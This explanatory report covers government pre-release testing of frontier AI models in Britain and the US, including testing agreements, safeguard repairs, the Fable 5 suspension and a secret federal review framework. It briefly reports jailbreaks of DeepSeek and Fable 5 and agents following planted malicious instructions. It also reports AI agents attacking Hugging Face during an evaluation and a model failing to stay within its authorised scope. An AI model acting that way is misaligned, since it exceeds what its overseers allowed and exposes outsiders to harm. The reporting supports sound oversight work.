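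On August 29, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word, in an open letter organised by PauseAI UK, a campaign group whose volunteers had emailed their MPs. The campaign's own page now lists 63 signatories, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and asked the company to do three things:

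- define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and give the exact dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the ones from Seoul. A spokesperson said its models underwent rigorous checks, including by AISI, as part of its "development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on March 25, although most people would take the spokesperson's statement to mean that AISI had tested it before release. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its other outside testers.

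The case against Google is strongest on transparency. In Seoul, it promised to explain how, "if at all", governments take part in assessing its models. It could have met that promise with one sentence in April, but took until late August. The Seoul text lets companies withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk, but it is hard to see how AISI's name qualified, especially since Google eventually disclosed it.

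It is less clear that Google broke a promise by sharing the model late. Neither the Seoul text nor Sunak's June 2023 announcement clearly required access before release. Under the Seoul text, Google's home government is the United States, even though DeepMind is based in London. Google could also argue that it didn't declare the model final until June 2025, so AISI may well have tested it before what Google considered the real launch.

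That defence has some merit, because Google runs Gemini on its own computers and could have changed the model or its filters if AISI had found something alarming in April. But early access is meant to find problems before millions of people can exploit them, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, only Google and any private testers it had hired could have done that. No disaster followed, and Google may have judged the risks correctly, but the British government had no opportunity to check that judgement before the public could use the model.

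Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies had apparently published late too, and that the group had picked Google partly because it was close by. He wanted laws instead of pledges. Peter Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by the time of the letter the government had delayed its plans for AI regulation.

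Google was more open about its next big model, Gemini 3 Pro, saying at its launch in November 2025 that it had given AISI early access. The letter may have helped, or Google may have had more time before that launch. Google signed its research memorandum with AISI in December 2025 and its agreement with the US center in May 2026. Narayan's statement confirmed that AISI was testing Argon in October 2026, but not whether testing had started before Google announced the model.

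### Microsoft, xAI and Meta

In May 2026, NIST announced an agreement to test Microsoft's models before release, but did not name any particular model. Microsoft has mostly sold other developers' frontier models, especially OpenAI's, so it has had fewer of its own to submit.

Microsoft has also acted as a tester. Its red team spent several weeks attacking OpenAI's GPT-5, using more than 70 specialists and almost a million automated conversations across 18 kinds of harm. It concluded that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. Few governments could match that effort, but Microsoft isn't a substitute for a government tester because it is a large investor in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models.

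xAI endorsed the Bletchley statement and signed the Seoul commitments, but its agreement with the US center came ten months after it released Grok 4. It did not publish a safety report with that model in July 2025, and TIME still counted the report as missing at the end of August. This makes it hard to tell whether any government had seen Grok 4 before its users did. xAI had promised in Seoul to explain the role of governments in its risk assessments, so the criticism of Google applies at least as strongly to xAI.

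Meta is the most important developer missing from the American agreements. By May 2026 the US center had announced agreements with five others. In 2024 Meta gave its partnership with the US center as a reason to refuse the British, but there is no public record of it later signing an agreement with the US center. It may have shared models privately, as Google did with Britain before the two signed anything public.

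Meta also published little safety information. Its model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and drew similar criticism. Meta released Muse Spark, its successor to Llama 4, in April 2026, a month before the center announced its new agreements.

### More than 40 evaluations

The center also gave the only public count of its testing in that May 2026 announcement. After describing tests before release, assessments after release and other research, NIST reported "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on leading models not yet on the market.

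NIST's count of 40 "such evaluations" covers tests both before and after release, with no breakdown, so it doesn't show how many models were tested before launch. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that "some" of the evaluations were on unreleased models. Some of those models may have been released since, and some may never have been.

The announcement also doesn't define what counts as one evaluation. When the American institute tested the upgraded Sonnet, it looked at biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. If the institute counted each of those separately, 40 evaluations would amount to about ten models. If it counted each model once, it would have tested more than two a month since November 2024, which is a lot for a small center with a $10 million budget. Testing several versions of the same model could also raise the total.

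Public documents connect the center to at least six named American models by then: o1-preview, o1, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Outsiders can't tell which models the remaining evaluations covered. That information would normally be in a system card, but an unreleased model usually doesn't have one, and a developer may leave out a government test.

The center has good reason to keep some names confidential, since naming an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans to competitors. It could still publish how many models it had tested, how many of the tests came before release and how many developers were involved. Those numbers would reveal little confidential information, and Congress could use them to judge whether the center needs more staff.

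### Chinese models

The center probably did not count its tests of Chinese models in that total, because NIST was describing work under the agreements, and the center has announced no agreement with a Chinese developer. It can test a model from a company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI only after the company publishes it. Open models can be tested before release, since an American company can give testers a copy before putting the model online. A Chinese company would need a great deal of trust in the US Commerce Department to do the same.

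In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. R1 had been available since January, and V3.1, the newest, since August. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

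These results were useful to companies choosing a model but came too late to affect the release. DeepSeek could publish a safer version, but nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded. The same would be true of Kimi K3, the Moonshot AI model the British and American testers assessed together in July 2026.

Testing after release has some advantages for the testers, however. They can run an open model on their own machines, take as long as they like and try to remove its safeguards, and they don't need the developer's permission to publish. So the DeepSeek report contained far more numbers than the center has usually given for American models. For comparison, it included scores for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which the center had tested before their release.

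There was a political motive for publishing these results. Lutnick presented the report as evidence that American AI dominated its Chinese rivals, and the center's job includes promoting American technology as well as measuring it. The motive is no reason to dismiss the results, because other researchers can download the same models and repeat the tests, which they can't do with a model that an American company has shown only to the government.

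## Has a government test changed a release?

Government tests have led developers to repair safeguards, both before and after launch. Tests that kept a model from customers are much harder to find. In the best-known cases of 2026, developers limited or cancelled releases because of their own tests, or the White House intervened because of other evidence. In these cases, no result that an institute obtained under an access agreement stopped a release.

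| Case | What happened | Who decided | Main evidence | Known role of government testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic (2025) | Repairs before and after launch | The two companies | The institutes' findings | Found the weaknesses |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No general release | Anthropic | Anthropic's view of the model's abilities | AISI tested it, with no known effect on the decision |
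| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Suspension for about 18 days | US government | A report by Amazon | Tested the safeguards before launch and again after the repair |
| GPT-5.6 (June and July 2026) | Wide launch about two weeks late | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Officials' view of the model's abilities | CAISI tested it during the delay |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Staged release, limits on hacking features | OpenAI | OpenAI's evaluations | AISI tested it, with no known effect on the decision |
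| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Planned release shelved | OpenAI | OpenAI's tests | None known |

### Repaired safeguards

The best evidence that testing changes a product comes from two accounts the companies published on September 12, 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how AISI spent months attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. The work began in May and continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and the August launch of GPT-5. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. The teams met about once a week.

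AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its rules, and some to train its filters further. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's staff learn how the system worked, but they attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. They found two new security weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed both within one business day, the fastest repair in the account.

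Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the classifiers that detect misuse of its models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the institutes examined them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and found weaknesses both before and after deployment. One discovery led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw.

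In these cases the companies made the decisions using evidence from the institutes. The institutes' contribution is unusually clear here, because a developer normally has its own testers looking for the same faults and doesn't need to say who found what. NIST (2025), the American center's parent agency, endorsed the two accounts as describing "concrete security improvements".

The accounts are still limited as evidence. The companies chose the examples, and they had little reason to publicize weaknesses they decided not to fix. Neither company mentions postponing a launch because of a finding. OpenAI says the British work was deliberately not tied to any one launch, and that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single test before release. That is probably right, since attackers keep looking for weaknesses after launch, but the view also suits a company that would rather not delay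 a release for testing.

### Restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its abilities and offered it to about 40 companies and organisations, some of them in the government, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*.

Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision, and Britain's AISI published striking results on the model's hacking ability later that month. Anthropic may have received results from a government privately before the announcement, but there is no public evidence that they affected its choice. AISI's findings did give other people a reason to think the restriction was sensible.

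The staged release of GPT-6 Astra is better documented. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* attributes this conclusion to internal evaluations from the previous few days and to "expert assessments". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

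OpenAI had another reason for caution, because in July its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that made work on its safeguards more urgent.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It said that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later the company released the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access program, and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most powerful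 hacking features for a small group of trusted testers. This restriction mattered more than the staged release, which was due to last only days.

OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the evaluations and chose the restriction. The experts it consulted may have included government testers, and AISI did test a pre-release version. But AISI published its evaluation 25 days after the launch, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had the most worrying result, about Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulation, before the launch.

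The case also suggests that a company's own rules can constrain it somewhat. OpenAI slowed its most valuable product for several weeks because of a document it first published in 2023, but nobody outside the company could have made it do so.

### Suspended and delayed releases

The US government did force a model off the market in June 2026, but it used export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners as Claude Mythos 5.

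Government testers had already examined Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. According to the statement, none found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says that Anthropic told the government about the planned release several times and that the government did not object.

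Two days after the launch, Amazon called administration officials. Its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials too. On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening, the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

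The government based this decision on Amazon's evidence. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, says it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests unprompted, although an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Either way, the evidence did not come from an institute working under an access agreement. Amazon was also not a neutral tester, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and develops its own AI models.

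The two sides gave different accounts of that day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat.

On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the research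 and found no risks that other public models didn't also pose, according to WPXI's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The government may have had evidence that neither of them saw. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same technique, but it could not say what the suspicion was based on.

A government test played a part in ending the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

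Government testing helped to put Anthropic's Fable 5 back on sale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that applies to the old safeguards too, as the wording suggests, the government had shut down a model whose safeguards its own testers considered strong.

GPT-5.6's release came closest to being held for a government test. In late June, the White House's cyber and science policy offices asked OpenAI to initially limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials had previewed the model's abilities, which a source described as "Mythos-like".

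OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was below the "Critical" level. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests against the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI also cited remaining uncertainty about the model's risks as a reason for a phased release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked the government picking the customers, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

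CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9, 13 days after the limited release.

The evidence that the test caused the delay is weak. The White House offices had asked for limits before CAISI finished, and CAISI's findings are not public. The wait was also about as long as OpenAI had expected. Altman had told employees he hoped to release the model a "couple of weeks later", and the company planned two more weeks of human testing anyway. CAISI's work probably added little to the wait, though a bad result might have added more.

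People also disagreed about whether OpenAI needed permission. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But about a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI had good reason to treat a polite request as something stronger, because it had just seen Anthropic lose its best product in one evening.

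In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. There is no public sign that a government asked for this. AISI had found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, so its work may have led OpenAI to look harder for it.

### Do tests work without the power to delay?

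OpenAI, Anthropic and both governments' testers defend private, advisory testing. The UK AI Security Institute says it works with developers to inform governments and to help companies strengthen their systems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits both governments' testers with "concrete improvements" to the company's products.

The defenders' case rests on trust and speed. Anthropic gave the testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and direct access to its classifiers' scores, and was in touch with them daily during critical phases. OpenAI disabled the system that would normally have banned AISI's testers for their behaviour. A company might share less with a body that could use the same information to block its launch. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly warned that the order against Fable 5 could discourage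 labs from being open with the government about their models.

The repairs of 2025 support this argument, because a regulator that had to issue a formal finding for each weakness would have struggled to get one fixed within a business day. But governments can get access through pressure as well as trust. Drug companies give regulators a great deal of unflattering data because they can't sell their products otherwise. Anthropic responded to the export controls by promising the US government more cooperation, including expanded early access to important models, staff to work alongside the testers and a significant amount of computing power. In public, the pressure seems to have worked, though Murphy may yet be right about other labs, or about what companies will say in private.

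Critics of voluntary testing, such as Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, want more than pledges. If testers can't delay a launch, they may mainly lend credibility to a decision the company has already made.

When Anthropic defended Fable 5 on June 12, it cited testing by the US government and AISI among its reasons for confidence. It gave one total for the hours that governments, private firms and its own staff had spent testing, so readers couldn't tell how many the government testers had contributed. The institutes have tried to prevent companies from using their tests this way by adding disclaimers, but a disclaimer in a technical report reaches fewer people than a company's statement that two governments have tested its product.

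But the critics' argument goes too far when applied to safeguards. OpenAI changed GPT-5's safeguards months before launch, while AISI was still trying to break them, so the testers helped shape the product it released. Testing can make a release safer even when the company has already decided to launch.

The argument is much stronger for dangerous abilities. A developer can retrain a filter in days, but it can't easily remove a hacking skill from a finished model. If testers find such a skill, the developer has to rely on its safeguards, limit who gets the model or delay the release. OpenAI relied on safeguards when it released GPT-5.5. AISI had no say in that decision, though it may well have been the right one.

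Advisory testing also offers no way to settle disagreements about how serious a problem is. Amodei thought the Fable 5 jailbreak was narrow, while officials thought it threatened national security, and the dispute escalated from phone calls to a worldwide shutdown within a day. CAISI was well placed to advise on who was right, but the controls stayed in place for 18 days. A government can have too much power over releases as well as too little, and in June 2026 that power and the technical expertise were in different offices. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the resolution but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox.

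### Why is there no known veto?

One explanation is that the testers found nothing bad enough to object to. The institutes have published no pass mark, so a model can't pass in any stricter sense. The joint tests in 2024 found that neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor o1 was much more dangerous than its predecessors, so there was little reason to hold them back. This explanation has become less convincing for hacking, where the models of 2026 could do things that plainly worried governments.

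Developers may also have fixed the problems quietly. The September 2025 accounts show that this happens, and the public learned of those repairs only because the companies chose to describe them. Developers often announce a launch only days ahead, if they announce it at all, so a company could postpone one by a week to repair a filter without anyone outside noticing. A government test may therefore have delayed a release without the public knowing.

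The remaining explanation is that the testers had no power to stop a release, however alarming their results. AISI has said since 2024 that it is not responsible for companies' release decisions, and the White House official said much the same about the American tests. An institute may also hesitate to object strongly, since a lab that dislikes the objection can decline to send its next model.

All three explanations are probably true of different models. The lack of power is the best documented, because both governments have stated it openly, but it doesn't rule out the other two. A tester with no veto might never have wanted one, or might have got what it wanted by asking. The strongest evidence would be a case where an institute advised against a launch and the company went ahead anyway. To find one, outsiders would need to know when the testers reported their findings, what they recommended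 and what the developer changed afterwards. OpenAI's account of its work with AISI, which is among the most detailed that any company has published, doesn't give dates for any of the British findings.

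## Who in Washington now tests, and who sees the results?

Two parts of the US government now test unreleased models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, has the deciding role in a classified test of models' hacking ability that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The US center in the Commerce Department still runs its own tests, but administration officials told it that month to stop publishing its reports. Officials see the results and developers see whatever the officials share, but the public sees almost nothing.

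### From a compulsory review to a voluntary one

In May 2026 news reports suggested that the White House was considering a compulsory government review of frontier models before release. The administration had scrapped Biden's reporting requirement on its first day, so this would have been a sharp change in policy. But Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and models capable of cyberattacks had thrown the administration's hands-off strategy into disarray, according to a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

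The White House had an order ready to sign that month. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration pulled it after tech leaders had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony. Trump said he didn't want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

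The abandoned draft was probably voluntary already. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, lists two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the Commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies in charge must consult. BGR doesn't list a switch from compulsory to voluntary, which would have been much more notable than either change, so the White House had presumably given up on compulsion before it drafted the order, if it ever seriously intended it. In the last weeks of May, the companies mainly won a shorter period of government access.

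### How the scheme works

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold for the results.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold.
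3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, defense officials. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

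The order gives no public definition of a covered frontier model, so a developer has to ask whether its next model will qualify. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer that takes part isn't guaranteed to see its full results.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply with the text. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. If the partners then spend three weeks repairing their systems, ordinary customers could wait seven weeks or more.

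The scheme covers only hacking. If a model were mediocre at breaking into networks but very good at helping people make a pathogen, the government would have to rely on the center's voluntary agreements to learn about the danger. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the scheme applies to models whose developers don't release the code, which leaves out models that anyone can download. That gap is odd, because early access for trusted partners would be especially useful for a model that nobody can withdraw once it's released.

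| | Agreements with the US center | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main testers** | Center's staff, with help from other agencies | National security agencies |
| **Subjects** | Hacking, biology, chemistry, safeguards | Hacking |
| **Time with the model before release** | No known minimum | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
| **Published terms** | Announcements only | The order, but not the framework that implements it |
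| **Published results** | Some, until June 2026 | None required |
| **Formal power to stop a release** | No | No |

Unlike Biden's 2023 order, Trump's requires nothing of developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

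### What a developer risks by declining

On paper, developers face no penalty under the order. Under one clause, its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

But another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Any developer deciding whether to take part now knows that the government can do this. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might examine how the suspension affects companies' compliance with the order.

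The lesson of that episode for developers is less clear. Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable 5 before its release, but this did not protect the company from the controls. A cynical competitor could conclude that handing over a model early just gives officials more time to find a reason to object. I suspect most labs would instead conclude that cooperating helps, because a company that had refused would have had less support in Washington when it needed the controls lifted.

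Federal contracts are another source of pressure. TechTarget doubted that the scheme would be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for their business, a group that includes most of the leading labs. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) likewise called the order "voluntary in form".

Taking part also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own red-team tests. Government computers that hold such details about several companies' models would be an attractive target for spies.

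Nobody outside the scheme can say how strong the pressure is, because no developer is publicly known to have refused. A refusal could easily stay secret, since neither the administration nor the companies have to disclose whether a company took part, CBS News found.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to finish the classified tests and the voluntary framework, which sets out how developers take part. A White House official said they had finished the framework on time, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The order had told the agencies to design it "with AI developers", but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when they were invited to a briefing on August 4.

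Representatives of several large tech companies attended that meeting in Washington and reviewed what Forlini (2026), in Fortune, called the current draft. Officials told them that the administration would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it. Companies that had not been at the meeting had to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they couldn't read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

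The scheme was in use within about a month. In early September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive". On September 10, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished and that the White House had not indicated when it might release it. The day before, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked Trump to make it public. The groups accepted in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts.

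A lawsuit has since produced a little information. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on September 1, asks a federal court to speed up the nonprofit's requests for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public demand government records. The memorandum argues that the order classifies only the method of testing, not the rules on early access or the choice of partners. A White House spokesperson seemed to concede that some of the material was unclassified, but said "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

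The first batch of records, 132 pages, arrived in mid-September almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little from it except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On October 30 the government refused to release any of the framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its list of the records. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds, using an exemption that applies only to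 classified material, so either officials had classified all or part of the framework or the spokesperson had been talking about something else. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

The list of withheld records is more informative than anything the White House has said about the scheme. It includes 28 records, nearly all of them emails, in which officials told labs which trusted partners they had cleared for early access to a model. The records show that officials were clearing partners by June 25, five weeks before the framework was finished and one day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and were still doing so on September 17. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, which suggests that labs propose their customers and officials approve them.

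Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because published questions could end up in a model's training data and ruin the tests. But publishing a definition of "trusted partner" wouldn't create that problem. The status is commercially valuable, because a bank or software company with early access can repair its systems before its competitors do. If the criteria are secret, a company that is turned down can't tell whether it failed a security check or was rejected for its political donations.

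Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* goes further, arguing that a secret review can't fulfil its basic purpose of building public trust. That is true of trust, but a secret review can still give the government time to protect its own systems. Allen's complaint that the scheme has no legal authority is also too strong, since a president doesn't need a new law to ask companies for help. It is more convincing if companies believe they can't refuse.

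### The center stops publishing

The Hindustan Times reports that in June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the US center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented the order. The center kept testing models and working with other agencies.

The instruction resulted partly from a dispute over who controls testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for model testing to give more weight to security, and the order was a win for them. It annoyed other officials, who thought it gave a new group the job the center was already doing. That same week, the White House published a national security memorandum whose section on AI threats named security officials but not the center. OpenAI argued for preserving the center's power, while David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing by anyone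 could slow innovation.

The White House also had the center take down its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the Commerce Department gave no explanation. There is no sign that the agreements ended, but removing the announcement made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies had agreed to.

The halt was meant to last while the administration carried out the order. The framework was ready by August, but in November the Associated Press reported that the center was still not publishing its research. The one known exception is an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, done jointly with AISI in July. Perhaps the British insisted on publishing it, or perhaps officials minded less about revealing weaknesses in a Chinese company's model.

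The halt made only a limited difference for American models, because the center had published few detailed results on them since the joint tests of 2024. System cards have not filled the gap. Transformer notes that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the center found. The center may have found nothing new or reported its findings privately, but before June it could have published its own account.

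### Questions from Congress

On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to senior officials about the government's limits on access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

The senators, who included Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, argued about trade as much as safety. They said that customers who think a secret process in Washington can cut off an American model overnight may choose a Chinese one. The senators wanted Congress to write the rules into law so that companies and their customers would know them in advance.

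Members of Congress also began asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, the Associated Press found. In November, the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center. The Commerce Department seems to have been slow to answer Congress on other matters too. On October 19, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick comply with requests he had not yet answered, according to the committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Democrats were in the minority, which limited what they could do if he didn't reply.

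### Closer to the White House

On October 12 Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's officials to the White House. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The center still formally belonged to the Commerce Department.

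Supporters of the change think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. Its budget had stayed at $10 million for three years, and in July Kratsios told a House hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", especially to hire people who could earn much more at a lab, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thought it would need closer to $100 million a year.

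The center also lacked influence when the government forced Anthropic's model offline. Transformer reported that the center had apparently tested the model days earlier, and that its findings had little effect on the decision. Officials who worked close to the president's advisers might have been harder to ignore. Britain offers some support for this, because AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister and the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart.

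Critics told the Associated Press that the center's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, worried that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Political officials who disliked a company might also want its test results to look worse than they were. The White House had already removed one director over his past at Anthropic.

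There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but there would be very little even if someone had, because the center no longer publishes the reports in which a change might show. Like the American center, Britain's AISI has moved closer to political power, in its case the prime minister. But AISI still publishes detailed results, so scientists elsewhere can notice if its conclusions don't match its numbers, a protection the American center has lost. The promised benefits were still hypothetical in November, when the center had neither more money nor a permanent director.

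### One official sets and applies the standard

Mingyan Liu raises a different objection to the classified scheme in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process has the expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

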